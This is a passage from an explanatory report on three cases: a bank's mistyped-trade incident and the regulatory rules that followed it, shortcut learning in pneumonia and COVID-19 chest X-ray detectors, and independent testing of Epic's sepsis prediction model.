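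Internal auditors reported in August 2020 that managers did not monitor how traders overrode soft blocks, and warned that mistaken orders might disrupt the market. That month, the PRA wrote to banks about the need for hard and soft blocks on large trades. Three months later, auditors tested controls in the bank's Delta One business, which included the trader's desk, and judged only 61% of them effective. Traders in another part of the bank changed a limit on the size of their automated quotes about 985 times in 14 months without the required approval, though only 31 changes were increases.

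The PRA acknowledged that Citigroup fixed a significant majority of the issues its auditors raised between 2018 and 2022, and an outside reviewer found that it acted promptly after the error. Within two weeks it added a $4 billion hard block on baskets, cut the limit for each stock from $2 billion to $250 million and returned the price threshold to 5%. The new basket limit is still 69 times what the trader intended to sell, so a basket mistyped as $580 million instead of $58 million would trigger only a soft warning.

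In May 2024 the FCA fined Citigroup £27,766,200 and the PRA fined it £33,880,000, each after a 30% discount for settling. The combined £61.6 million exceeded the trading loss, whereas Knight's penalty had been less than 3% of its loss. 11KBW (2024), a barristers' chambers with a member who advised the PRA, described the case as the PRA's first enforcement under its algorithmic trading rules.

### What the rules now require

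The US SEC adopted Regulation SCI in November 2014. It applies mainly to exchanges, clearing houses and some other large trading venues, which must test their systems, report serious faults to the SEC and review their compliance at least once a year. The Market Access Rule, not Regulation SCI, still covers limits on brokers' orders.

The European Union's rules for trading firms, known as RTS 6, are more detailed. The 2017 regulation, which also requires the execution throttle and the five-second alerts, took effect in January 2018, and Britain kept its own version after leaving the EU. A firm must test an algorithm away from the live market, then release it with preset limits on how much it can trade. The firm must also have a kill switch and check every order's price, value and volume.

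Each year the firm must assess itself against these requirements, validate its systems and stress-test them to show they can handle twice the peak message traffic of the previous six months. Knight's risk screen failed to keep up on a busy morning, and this test would be a useful check for that problem.

RTS 6 also allows a firm to release a blocked order only in exceptional cases, after risk staff have checked it and a designated person has approved it. Soft blocks that a trader can dismiss with one click are hard to reconcile with that rule. At Citigroup, the person who made the mistake also decided whether to override the warnings.

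The PRA's shorter rules require banks to have suitable limits, prevent erroneous orders, and fully test and monitor their systems. The PRA also expects banks to test algorithms and risk controls before use and periodically afterward. Citigroup had tested each system separately, but had not tested an order's full path from the trader's screen through CitiSmart to the exchange. Such a test might well have revealed that London lacked the block New York had.

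These rules can apply even when a person enters the order. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates the EU's national market regulators, counts a trade as algorithmic if a computer decides any part of the order beyond where to send it, according to JD Supra's *ESMA supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading in the EU*. The Citigroup trader chose what to sell, but software chose when to sell and in what amounts.

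### What supervisors found in 2025 and 2026

The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (August 2025) examined the latest self-assessment and validation report from each of ten firms that trade with their own money. Linklaters' *FCA finds shortcomings in algorithmic trading controls* reported that most of the firms understood their obligations, but that the review found weaknesses in governance, testing, the release of new algorithms and the detection of market abuse. A&O Shearman's *UK FCA multi-firm review findings of algorithmic trading controls under MiFID* (2025) reported that self-assessments and validation had improved, but Regulation Tomorrow's *FCA multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) noted that some firms' self-assessments had not covered every part of RTS 6.

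That omission can let a missing control go unnoticed for years. In June 2018, Citigroup's auditors tested 19 controls in its Delta One business and concluded that all were operating effectively, though four were badly designed. As at Knight, testing the existing controls did not reveal the missing ones. A review of ten firms' documents has a similar weakness, since it cannot show whether their limits would stop a bad order.

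ESMA's results, announced in July 2025, were somewhat more encouraging. It found that most investment firms had built pre-trade controls into their trading and risk management, according to Mondo Visione's *ESMA Finds Convergence Opportunities For Pre-Trade Controls* (2025). The 2022 flash crash in Nordic share prices, which happened on the morning of Citigroup's error, had prompted national regulators to carry out the checks in 2024.

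In February 2026, ESMA (2026) issued a briefing for national regulators because they had been supervising firms differently on pre-trade controls, governance, testing and the use of outside suppliers. The briefing includes guidance on hard and soft blocks, and ESMA expects firms to be able to explain how AI affects their algorithms' decisions, according to Linklaters' *MiFID II ESMA issues supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading*. Outside suppliers were already an issue in 2013. HanMag had bought a license for its trading software nine months before it failed, and Chinese investigators looked into whether Everbright's supplier was at fault.

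## Pneumonia and COVID-19 image detectors that relied on shortcuts, 2018 to 2022

An image classifier can score well in tests without detecting any disease by relying on a shortcut, such as a sign of which hospital took the X-ray. In 2018 researchers found pneumonia detectors that relied on shortcuts, and in 2020 other teams published hundreds of papers on COVID-19 detectors, many of them trained on data that made the problem much worse. Mammography software had spread to most American clinics before anyone tested it properly, but few if any doctors relied on these newer detectors, and researchers reported their faults in papers.

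### Pneumonia X-rays from three hospital systems

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, tested whether a detector would work at hospitals that had supplied none of its training data. They collected 158,323 chest X-rays from the NIH's own research hospital, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, and a patient care network in Indiana. They rebuilt CheXNet, a neural network that other researchers had trained on the NIH X-rays, and trained versions of it on X-rays from the NIH, Mount Sinai, and both. They kept the Indiana X-rays for testing. The table gives the AUROC of each version on X-rays that were not used to train it.

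| Trained on | NIH | Mount Sinai | NIH and Mount Sinai pooled | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The networks trained on X-rays from NIH and Mount Sinai each did worse on the other hospital's X-rays than on their own. The network trained on both sets scored 0.931 on the pooled X-rays but only 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana.

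The network scored 0.931 on the mixture of NIH and Mount Sinai X-rays, but only 0.733 on the NIH X-rays alone and 0.805 on the Mount Sinai X-rays alone. It did better on the mixture because 34.2% of Mount Sinai's X-rays showed pneumonia, compared with 1.2% of the NIH's. In the mixture, about 91% of the X-rays with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai and about 80% of those without it came from the NIH, so a network that could tell the two hospitals apart would usually rank an X-ray with pneumonia above one without it.

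To check that this was possible, Zech and colleagues trained another network to identify which hospital an X-ray came from. It was right for over 99.9% of X-rays from NIH (22,050 of 22,062) and Mount Sinai (8,386 of 8,388), and for about 96% of those from Indiana. One clue was the metal token that technicians place beside the patient to mark left or right, which differs between hospitals. Cropping out the tokens would not have solved the problem. The researchers divided each image into 49 regions, and in a sample of NIH X-rays, an average of 36 regions were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. Differences in scanners, image processing or file compression could leave such traces across a whole image.

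A network built for a single hospital can have the same problem. At Mount Sinai, a network correctly identified whether each of the 6,254 test X-rays came from the wards or the emergency department. The researchers later found that the two departments used scanners from different manufacturers and that the hospital's archive stored the emergency department's images with black and white reversed. Pneumonia was also more common on the wards (41.1% of X-rays, against 32.8% in the emergency department), so a detector could improve its accuracy by recognizing the scanner.

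### Why recognizing the hospital pays

Suppose a network trains on 1,000 X-rays from each of two hospitals. Hospital A treats very ill patients, and 300 of its X-rays show pneumonia. Hospital B does mostly routine check-ups, and only 10 of its X-rays do. The network detects no sign of disease, but it can tell the hospitals apart by the lettering in the corner. It therefore gives every patient at A a 30% chance of pneumonia and every patient at B a 1% chance. If the alert threshold is 10%, the results are:

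| | Pneumonia | No pneumonia | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A (alert) | 300 | 700 | 1,000 |
| Hospital B (no alert) | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |
| Total | 310 | 1,690 | 2,000 |

The sensitivity is 300/310, or 97%, and the specificity is 990/1,690, or 59%. For a tool that gives only two different scores:

AUROC = (sensitivity + specificity) / 2

The resulting AUROC is 0.78, higher than that of Zech's NIH network on the NIH's own X-rays. At a third hospital with unfamiliar lettering, the network would have no useful signal and its AUROC would be 0.5.

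Training pushes a network toward this shortcut because the shortcut lowers the error that training is designed to reduce. Without any information from the images, a network would give all 2,000 patients the average chance of pneumonia, 15.5%. Giving 30% to patients at A and 1% to patients at B instead cuts the average error by about 23% under cross-entropy, the error measure that Zech and colleagues used. Lettering is also much easier to learn to recognize than the faint shadows of pneumonia.

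Zech and colleagues did the same calculation with their real data. Ranking patients by hospital alone gave an AUROC of 0.861 on the pooled set.

They also drew five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, and varied each hospital's pneumonia rate while keeping the overall rate at 5%.

| NIH pneumonia rate | Mount Sinai pneumonia rate | AUROC, pooled test | AUROC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
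| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

When the pneumonia rates were equal, recognizing the hospital did not help the network, and it scored about the same in both tests. The pooled score rose as the gap between the rates grew. This is better evidence than the first comparison because the researchers changed only the pneumonia rates, which ruled out most other explanations. The decline in Indiana is less certain because only 39 of the Indiana X-rays showed pneumonia and the margins of error on those scores overlap.

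The network trained on both hospitals scored 0.931 in the pooled test and 0.815 in Indiana, but the pooled score was inflated, and 0.815 is close to what the network achieved inside Mount Sinai. It also scored higher in Indiana than either of the other networks, though that could be chance. For a hospital choosing software, however, the effect is much the same as if the network had got worse. With the threshold set to catch at least 95% of cases, the network flagged about 2,940 of the 3,807 Indiana X-rays, and 38 of the flagged images showed pneumonia. In the pooled test 28% of its alerts were correct, compared with 1.3% in Indiana. Much of that fall occurred because pneumonia was rare among the Indiana X-rays. Even with the pooled specificity, only about 3% of the alerts would have been correct.

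The researchers also acknowledged a weakness in their labels. Their software for reading Mount Sinai's reports counted an X-ray as positive if the radiologist mentioned pneumonia as a possibility, a looser rule than the other two sources used. Some of the difference between the hospitals therefore came from labeling rather than illness. This doesn't undermine the result, because a network can exploit either kind of difference equally well.

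Some shortcuts hold at every hospital and are still useless. Many X-rays of a collapsed lung show the chest tube that doctors insert to treat it, so a network may learn to detect the tube. It would then do well in tests anywhere but could miss new patients in an emergency department, who have no tube yet. (A sepsis score that counts antibiotics a doctor has already ordered has a similar flaw.)

### How researchers assembled the COVID-19 datasets

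When COVID-19 spread in early 2020, laboratory tests were scarce in many places, while chest X-rays were cheap and quick. *Automatic coronavirus disease 2019 diagnosis based on chest radiography and deep learning* notes that two European radiology societies strongly advised against using X-rays as a first-line test. Many researchers were still drawn to the idea of automating the reading of X-rays. Few had images of COVID-19 patients from their own hospitals, so most downloaded what they could find.

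DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, reconstructed a typical dataset. The positive images were 408 X-rays of 262 patients from an online collection, much of which came from figures in scientific papers. The negative images came from the same 112,120 NIH X-rays that Zech had used, all taken at one American hospital between 1992 and 2015. Because the positive and negative images came from separate collections, any consistent difference between the collections predicted the disease perfectly in training, which the researchers called "worst-case" confounding. In Zech's data, the hospital was a strong clue to the diagnosis but not a perfect one.

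The team trained networks on this dataset as the published studies had, then tested them on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain. The networks lost half their predictive performance. This presumably means half their margin over guessing, because halving a high AUROC would leave a network at about 0.5 or below.

Networks trained on the Spanish data also did badly on the first dataset. The Spanish data were supposed to be a cleaner comparison, since the positive and negative images came from one region and one research team had published both. But the negative X-rays came from a single hospital and the positive ones from several, and the two sets were from different periods. Those differences were apparently enough for the networks to rely on shortcuts.

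DeGrave and colleagues considered other reasons for the drop. Large networks might be especially prone to shortcuts, so the team tried simpler models, which did no better. The Spanish patients had been diagnosed by laboratory test, and some might have had normal-looking lungs. The team then counted patients as positive only if their radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19, but the gap remained.

### What the networks were looking at

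The researchers first used saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect a network's score. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted places where radiologists do not normally look for COVID-19: the left-right markers, arrows that authors had drawn on published figures, the edges of the image, the diaphragm and the outline of the heart.

A saliency map shows which parts of an image a network's score is sensitive to but can't prove that a particular feature matters, so the team edited the X-rays to find out. They swapped the markers between an X-ray with COVID-19 and one without. The network's estimated odds of COVID-19 rose about a millionfold for the patient without the disease and fell by a factor of nearly 300 for the patient with it. Swapping random patches of the same size 1,000 times had much less effect. Moving the shoulders of a patient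 without COVID-19 to the top of the image, where they tended to appear in the COVID-19 images, raised the odds about 700-fold. These figures are from individual images and are not averages, but a marker's style has no bearing on any patient's risk.

The team also trained a second kind of network to alter healthy X-rays until they resembled COVID-19 ones, and vice versa. The network changed the markers and borders, but it also made the lungs cloudier or clearer, as a radiologist would expect. The detectors could therefore have learned some real signs of the disease, but the researchers concluded that these accounted for only a minority of the detectors' performance.

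Testing on outside data does not expose every shortcut. Networks can tell men from women on X-rays, even at new hospitals. If more of the COVID-19 patients in both the original and outside datasets were men, recognizing sex could improve a network's results on both. The direction of the X-ray beam causes a similar problem. Roberts, Driggs and colleagues (2020), in *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning*, point out that technicians usually X-ray very sick patients from the front because these patients cannot stand for the standard view from behind. A network can learn to associate the front view with severe illness, and that association will hold at most hospitals.

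DeGrave and colleagues tested their own reconstructions, not the published detectors. In Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, DeGrave said that researchers tend to publish directions for building a model rather than the trained model itself, and that the same directions can produce many different models. His team therefore built hundreds of variants. The results are good evidence against the way researchers were building these detectors, but they cannot show how badly any particular published detector would have performed.

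Some direct evidence comes from a detector for CT scans, the more detailed images that a rotating X-ray scanner produces. *Systematic investigation into generalization of COVID-19 CT deep learning models* (2021) reports that the detector's accuracy fell from 87.68% to 56.16% on a different dataset. If half of the scans in that dataset showed COVID-19, guessing would have scored 50%. The detector's study was the only one in the paper's literature review that had tested its model on independent data.

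### Two reviews of the COVID-19 models

Roberts and colleagues searched for every paper from January to October 2020 that described a machine learning model for diagnosing COVID-19 or predicting its course from chest X-rays or CT scans. The search returned 2,212 papers, of which 319 proved relevant after a full reading. Only 61 described their methods well enough for a detailed review. The reviewers judged none of the models in those papers fit for clinical use.

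The reviewers' verdict covers 61 papers, not 2,212 models. Roberts and colleagues acknowledged that they had excluded several high-quality papers from leading journals because the papers left out technical details. Still, a hospital could hardly rely on a model whose makers had not explained how they built it.

Many of the faults gave the networks a shortcut or hid one:

- Sixteen of the 61 papers used a collection of pneumonia X-rays from children aged one to five as their comparison group. The COVID-19 patients were mostly adults, so a network could score well by telling adults from children.
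- Only 13 papers reported an external validation. One of those had unknowingly tested its model on the data it was trained on.
- Some public datasets were "Frankenstein" datasets, which people had stitched together from other collections and released under a new name. One combined several collections without anyone noticing that one of them already contained another, so the same X-ray could end up in both training and testing.

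The reviewers also cite an experiment in which other researchers removed the lungs from the X-rays. A network could still identify which collection an image came from, with an AUROC between 0.92 and 0.9997, and could "diagnose" COVID-19 with an AUROC of 0.68.

In the second review, *Prediction models for diagnosis and prognosis of covid-19*, Wynants, Van Calster and colleagues (2020) assessed models that used symptoms, blood tests or scans, and updated the review as new models appeared. They rated each model's risk of bias, the risk that flaws in the study had made the model look better than it was.

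| Search up to | Models and validations in total | Diagnostic models based on images | Risk of bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 April 2020 | 66 | 34 | High or unclear for all |
| 1 July 2020 | 232 | 75 | High or unclear for all |
| 17 February 2021 | 731 | 75 (no longer updated) | For the 606 prognostic ones: 545 high, 32 unclear, 29 low |

The total grew elevenfold in ten months. Some reported scores were almost perfect, and one imaging model in the April 2020 version had an AUROC of 0.996 in an external validation. That test compared Chinese patients who had COVID-19 with Americans who did not, so it had the same flaw as DeGrave's first dataset.

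By July 2020, the most common faults in the COVID-19 models that Wynants and colleagues reviewed were using unsuitable comparison patients, leaving out patients whose outcome was not yet known, fitting models too closely to small samples, and reporting unclearly. Of the models, 35% had no description of the patients or setting they were meant for. The reviewers considered two models promising, one for diagnosis and one for prognosis, and urged others to test them on more patients.

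A model with a high risk of bias may still work, but its makers have not shown that it does. In the last version of the review, Wynants and colleagues report that prognostic models with a low risk of bias had AUROCs of 0.77 to 0.93 in the studies that developed them, but 0.56 to 0.78 in external validations. The reviewers stopped covering diagnostic models after the July 2020 search because laboratory tests had become widely available, which also removed much of the need for an X-ray detector.

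### Whether any of them reached patients

Nearly all of this evidence concerns published models, and publication does not show that a model was used on patients. The best-known possible exception is COVID-Net, an early X-ray detector whose method DeGrave's team copied. Several hospitals installed it, according to the University of Washington's Allen School (2021), but it is unclear whether doctors used it for patients or only for research.

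DeGrave said that nobody knew everywhere these models were in use, but thought it safe to assume that clinical use was "rare or nonexistent". Most doctors diagnosed COVID-19 with a laboratory test, and hospitals worried about liability had good reason to avoid untested software. Widespread harm is therefore unlikely, although without records of use nobody can rule out individual cases. If a hospital had used such a detector to decide which patients to isolate, a false negative could have put an infectious patient on an open ward.

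The clearest harm was that researchers wasted effort when they had little to spare. Many of the teams would have learned more by testing an existing model on their own hospital's patients than by building another from the same public images.

### X-ray software for tuberculosis

Some X-ray software is useful despite the problem of shortcuts. In 2021 the World Health Organization recommended software as an alternative to human readers for tuberculosis screening on chest X-rays of people aged 15 and over. Many countries with a lot of tuberculosis have too few radiologists, so without software the X-rays often go unread. The software scores each X-ray but does not make the diagnosis, and a high score leads to a laboratory test, usually of sputum.

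Bad data can affect tuberculosis detectors too. DeGrave and colleagues list an earlier tuberculosis detector among the systems whose training images came from sources with different rates of the disease. Sputum tests help because a screening program can compare the software's scores with laboratory results from its own area, particularly if it also tests some people with low scores.

Screening programs also have to choose their own alert thresholds. In an invented example, a program screens 10,000 people, of whom 100 have tuberculosis:

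| Alert threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity | Sputum tests needed | Cases missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 95% | 80% | 2,075 | 5 |
| 60 | 85% | 92% | 877 | 15 |

If the laboratory can process only 1,000 samples, the program has to use the higher threshold and miss ten more cases. In a prison where 500 of 10,000 people had tuberculosis, the higher threshold would miss 50 more cases than the lower one, which would be much harder to justify.

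The sensitivity and specificity at a given threshold can also vary by place. Healed tuberculosis scars can look like active disease, so a threshold that works well among young factory workers may raise far too many alerts among older people who have had tuberculosis. A manufacturer cannot choose the right threshold for every country in advance.

### Newer models and attempts at a remedy

More recent work still finds that performance drops on unfamiliar data, even within one institution. In *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024) tested a COVID-19 X-ray model on two sets of patients from the same institution. Its AUROC was 0.76 on the first set and 0.67 on the second. Shortcuts may not explain the drop, because the second set ran almost eleven months longer, and the disease, its treatment and the patients all changed during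 that time. Even the 0.76 is far below the near-perfect scores of 2020.

*A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs*, a 2025 paper, notes that more data will not necessarily help with shortcut learning, and that the problem is not confined to COVID-19 or to particular network designs. It presents free software that checks large collections of X-rays for problems before anyone trains a model on them. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes another way to check, which is to train networks to look for one specific shortcut at a time, such as a difference in sharpness or contrast between positive and negative images. These networks detected both differences in COVIDx, an early public COVID-19 dataset compiled by computer scientists, but neither in three datasets compiled by medical professionals.

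Researchers can sometimes remove a known shortcut during training. Janizek and Erion (2020), in *An Adversarial Approach for the Robust Classification of Pneumonia from Chest Radiographs*, trained a pneumonia detector so that its scores could not depend on whether the X-ray was taken from the front or from behind. It did better at an outside hospital than a standard network. This works because both views include sick and healthy patients, so the network can compare them within the same view. Janizek told the Allen School that such techniques fail when every positive case comes from one source and every negative case from another, because nothing in the data separates the disease from the source. He and DeGrave therefore advise that each hospital in a study contribute patients with and without the disease.

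## The Epic sepsis model and the patients it missed, 2018 to 2024

By 2021, hundreds of American hospitals had installed a sepsis alarm that Epic Systems supplied with its hospital record software and few outsiders had tested. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, found that the alarm's first version, ESM v1, missed two-thirds of the patients who developed sepsis at the University of Michigan's hospital, even though it flagged almost a fifth of all patients. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, found that the alarm did no better than guessing before doctors had started to act on their own suspicions.

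### How ESM v1 turned a record into a score

ESM v1 is a logistic regression. It adds the weighted facts about a patient to a constant and converts the total, *z*, into a probability:

probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*))

The software reports the probability as a score from 0 to 100. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, said in Michigan Medicine's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* that the score is the patient's percentage chance of developing sepsis within six hours. Healthcare IT News' *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research* reports that the software uses 50 inputs, including blood results, vital signs, other illnesses, past hospital visits and medication orders. The software recalculated the score every 15 minutes according to Wong and colleagues, or every 20 according to Kamran and colleagues.

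The medication orders included antibiotics, which doctors give to patients they already suspect of having an infection. The model is proprietary, so this example uses invented weights: a constant of −4.6, plus 0.4 for a fever, 0.5 for a fast pulse and 1.2 for an antibiotic order.

| Facts in the record | *z* | Score |
|---|---|---|
| None of the three | −4.6 | 1.0 |
| Fever and fast pulse | −3.7 | 2.4 |
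| Fever, fast pulse and an antibiotic order | −2.5 | 7.6 |

With an alert threshold of 6, the alert appears only after the doctor has ordered the drug. The patient is no sicker in the last row than in the row above it.

Each hospital chose its own threshold. Epic recommended a value between 5 and 8, and a committee at Michigan chose 6. Even if the scores were perfectly accurate, a patient who scored exactly 6 would have only a 6% chance of developing sepsis in the next six hours. A hospital that followed Epic's advice therefore had to expect many false alarms.

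### What Epic trained it to predict

Epic fitted the model's weights to about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems from 2013 to 2015. It counted patients as having had sepsis if the hospital had billed for treating it. It set the time of onset at the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests.

Billing records were convenient because every American hospital keeps them and nobody has to reread thousands of charts. But hospitals and even departments bill differently, and a patient whose doctors never recognized her sepsis may leave without a sepsis code on her bill. The training data would then count her as not having sepsis, although the alarm is supposed to find patients like her. Singh told the University of Michigan that Epic had in effect built a model to predict sepsis that clinicians recognized, at the time they recognized it.

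### How it reached hundreds of hospitals

By 2021, 56% of US hospitals and health systems used Epic's software. Hospitals that kept their records with Epic could add its sepsis model without connecting another company's product. Wong and colleagues attributed the spread of such algorithms to this ease of integration and to loose federal regulation, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking debate, researchers question validity of Epic's sepsis prediction model*.

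Epic also had success stories to show buyers. Epic (2019) announced that Lee Health, a hospital group in Florida, had cut deaths by 20% since 2015 by treating sepsis earlier, with the model's help. Besides the alerts, the program included a standard set of treatment orders and a detailed checklist, so even if it caused the fall in deaths, the model may have contributed little. Epic's director of nursing told Healthcare IT News that the model found about 10% more septic patients in time than the older rule based on temperature, pulse, breathing and white blood cells.

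Customers had an information sheet that gave the model's accuracy as an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83. According to *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, this range came from studies at three sites, and Epic gave no single best estimate. In Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*, Epic said that its accuracy data were available on its website for customers.

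Singh looked into the sepsis model because his university's health system had asked him to chair a committee on its uses of machine learning. The health system had licensed the model, and he could find no independent test of how well it worked.

### The Michigan test

Wong, Singh and their colleagues reviewed the records of adults admitted to Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's hospital system, between 6 December 2018 and 20 October 2019. They excluded stays in which staff could have received a real alert, since an alert might have led to earlier treatment and changed the result. That left 38,455 stays by 27,697 patients. They counted a stay as flagged if the score would have set off an alert before the patient met the criteria for sepsis.

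The researchers also replaced Epic's outcome label. They counted a patient as having sepsis if she met the surveillance criteria of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). They also counted patients with a diagnostic code for sepsis, but only if the code was accompanied by two signs of inflammation and one sign of organ failure, all within six hours.

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
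|---|---|---|---|
| Score reached 6 | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| Score stayed below 6 | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The sensitivity is 843/2,552, or 33%, and the specificity is 29,775/35,903, or 83%. The positive predictive value is 843/6,971, or 12%, so clinicians would have had to check about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis. If they had instead rechecked patients each time their scores passed the threshold, looking for sepsis that would begin within four hours, they would have had to evaluate 109 patients to find one case.

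Over the whole period, the model would have flagged about 22 patients a day, 19 of whom never developed sepsis, and missed five a day who did. The hypothetical tool in the first section was also wrong in 86% of its alerts, but its sensitivity was 80%, so it missed only a fifth of cases. A busy hospital might put up with that many false alarms if the tool flagged almost every patient with sepsis.

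The model's AUROC was 0.63, against 0.76 to 0.83 in Epic's figures. Wong and colleagues also judged it poorly calibrated, meaning its predicted risks did not match how often patients developed sepsis.

### The 183 patients

An alarm is most useful for patients whose doctors have not noticed the problem. Wong and colleagues looked for them by checking when each patient with sepsis received antibiotics, and counted treatment as timely if it began before sepsis set in or within three hours afterwards. Of the 843 septic patients whom the model flagged, 183 had not received timely antibiotics. Of the 1,709 it missed, 60% had. The remaining numbers follow by subtraction:

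| | Timely antibiotics | Late or none | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 660 | 183 | 843 |
| Not flagged | about 1,025 | about 684 | 1,709 |
| Total | about 1,685 | about 867 | 2,552 |

The 183 patients were 7% of everyone with sepsis in the study, and this figure became one of its best-known results. Some news reports got it slightly wrong. Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* made it sound like a share of the patients whom clinicians had missed. Clinicians had missed about 867 patients, the ones who most needed an alarm, and the model flagged only 21% of them.

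Doctors working without the model's alerts treated about 66% of the septic patients in time, twice the share that the model flagged. The model flagged 39% of patients who received timely antibiotics and 21% of those who did not. This may be because obvious cases of sepsis are easier for both doctors and software to detect, or because the score partly reflected what the doctors had already done.

### Epic's reply

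Epic objected that the researchers had tested a hypothetical setup, without the tuning a hospital does before switching the model on. In the company's view, a threshold of 6 suits a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, while ward doctors and nurses should use a higher one to reduce false alarms.

Epic is right that one threshold need not suit every user, but 6 was within its recommended range. At that threshold the model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients, and at a higher one it would have missed more. Epic acknowledged this trade-off between false alarms and missed cases in its statement. EHRIntelligence reported on another study of the model in which higher thresholds reduced false alarms but left too many missed cases and made late detection worse. The choice of threshold also can't explain the AUROC of 0.63, which does not depend on the threshold.

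The company's better argument was that a hospital using the model in real time would probably have identified the 183 patients, who might otherwise have been missed. At one hospital over ten and a half months, that is about four patients a week whose treatment could have started sooner. But nurses or doctors would have to assess 38 flagged patients for every one of the 183, and keep taking the alerts seriously after the first few dozen. Whether that is worth it depends on how quickly staff can rule out sepsis, which the study did not measure.

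### Which definition of sepsis was right

Singh told the University of Michigan that the two sides differed over "the onset and timing of sepsis". He did not call Epic's analysis wrong, but said its definition was not the one that mattered to patients or hospitals. On Twitter, he asked people not to ridicule Epic, but he also thought a company that both builds models and controls the platform for other developers' models deserved closer scrutiny.

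So both AUROCs can be correct. Somebody had recognized the illness in most patients billed for sepsis, and these patients may well be easier to pick out than those who meet clinical criteria but whom nobody noticed. NHLBI, a US government health institute, said that Epic based its definition on sepsis-related treatment and care, whereas Michigan's came from the CDC and Medicare. A hospital that buys an alarm to find overlooked patients would learn more from Michigan's figure.

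Patients may not meet the clinical criteria for sepsis until hours after doctors would start treatment. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* describes a survey in which 153 clinicians read eight real cases and chose when to start antibiotics. On average, they chose to start 7.0 hours before the patient met the Sepsis-3 definition. On that evidence, an alarm that perfectly predicted Sepsis-3 three hours ahead would come four hours later than the doctors wanted.

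### Scores that rise after the doctor acts

Kamran and colleagues, also at Michigan, tested whether ESM v1 could identify patients with sepsis before their doctors suspected it. They used 77,582 hospital stays from October 2018 to December 2020, of which 3,766 (4.9%) involved sepsis. They treated orders for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, blood cultures, and lactate tests as signs that a clinician already suspected sepsis. Lactate builds up in the blood when organs are short of oxygen.

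In a hypothetical case, a man's doctor orders a lactate test and blood cultures at 9 a.m. His score reaches 6 at 10 a.m., and he meets the criteria for sepsis at noon. Whether the model is credited with detecting his sepsis depends on which scores are counted. The table shows his result under each of the study's three methods, alongside the results for all patients.

| Scores counted | This patient | AUROC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
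|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole stay | Flagged | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the sepsis criteria were met | Flagged | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Also before any of the four orders | Missed | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The AUROC for the whole stay is excellent but has almost no practical use, because it includes scores from patients who were already known to have sepsis. The second method is similar to that of Wong and colleagues and gave nearly the same AUROC. Only the third method shows how well the software could have warned a doctor who did not suspect sepsis, and on that test the software did no better than guessing.

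In 85% of the stays with sepsis, as in this man's, clinicians placed at least one of the four orders before the patient met the criteria. Antibiotic orders came a median of 55 minutes before that point, blood cultures 46 minutes and lactate tests 43 minutes. A lactate test was the first sign of suspicion in almost half of the stays.

Counting only scores from before a blood culture order lowered the AUROC to 0.53, while counting only those from before a fluid order left it at 0.61. Doctors often order blood cultures when they strongly suspect sepsis, and give fluids for many other reasons, so this difference is what one would expect if the score reflected their suspicions. Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds* quotes a news release in which Jenna Wiens, the study's senior researcher, said that some of the data behind the score probably encoded clinicians'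 suspicions, "perhaps unintentionally".

A less damning explanation for part of the fall is that a model has less data early in a stay. By the time clinicians placed the first of the four orders, a septic patient's record held a median of 22 laboratory and medication orders, compared with 79 by the time the patient met the criteria. To separate the two effects, the researchers built a simple model that left out doctors' orders and used only vital signs, nurses' assessments, age and similar details, and past visits. Its AUROC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. This drop was 0.09, compared with 0.15 for ESM v1, so about three-fifths of ESM v1's drop may be due to having less and earlier data, and the rest to the loss of information about treatment.

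The scoring method may also have understated the model's performance. Kamran and colleagues used the highest score from each stay up to the cut-off. Patients with sepsis met the criteria a median of five hours after admission and usually had orders before that, so their highest score came from only a few. Patients without sepsis stayed a median of 86 hours, which gave them more chances of one high score. If the researchers counted most of those hours, this would help explain how an AUROC could fall below 0.5, which would otherwise mean that healthier patients scored higher.

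Even so, the model did not work as an early warning. Before treatment, it predicted sepsis no better than a handful of vital signs and the patient's age, which a model able to detect sepsis before the staff did should at least have beaten. University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) notes that data that help a model identify sepsis may enter the record too late to help the clinician.

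Epic told Becker's that several organizations had studied the same model in clinical use, with other workflows, and had published good results for patients.

### Results at other hospitals

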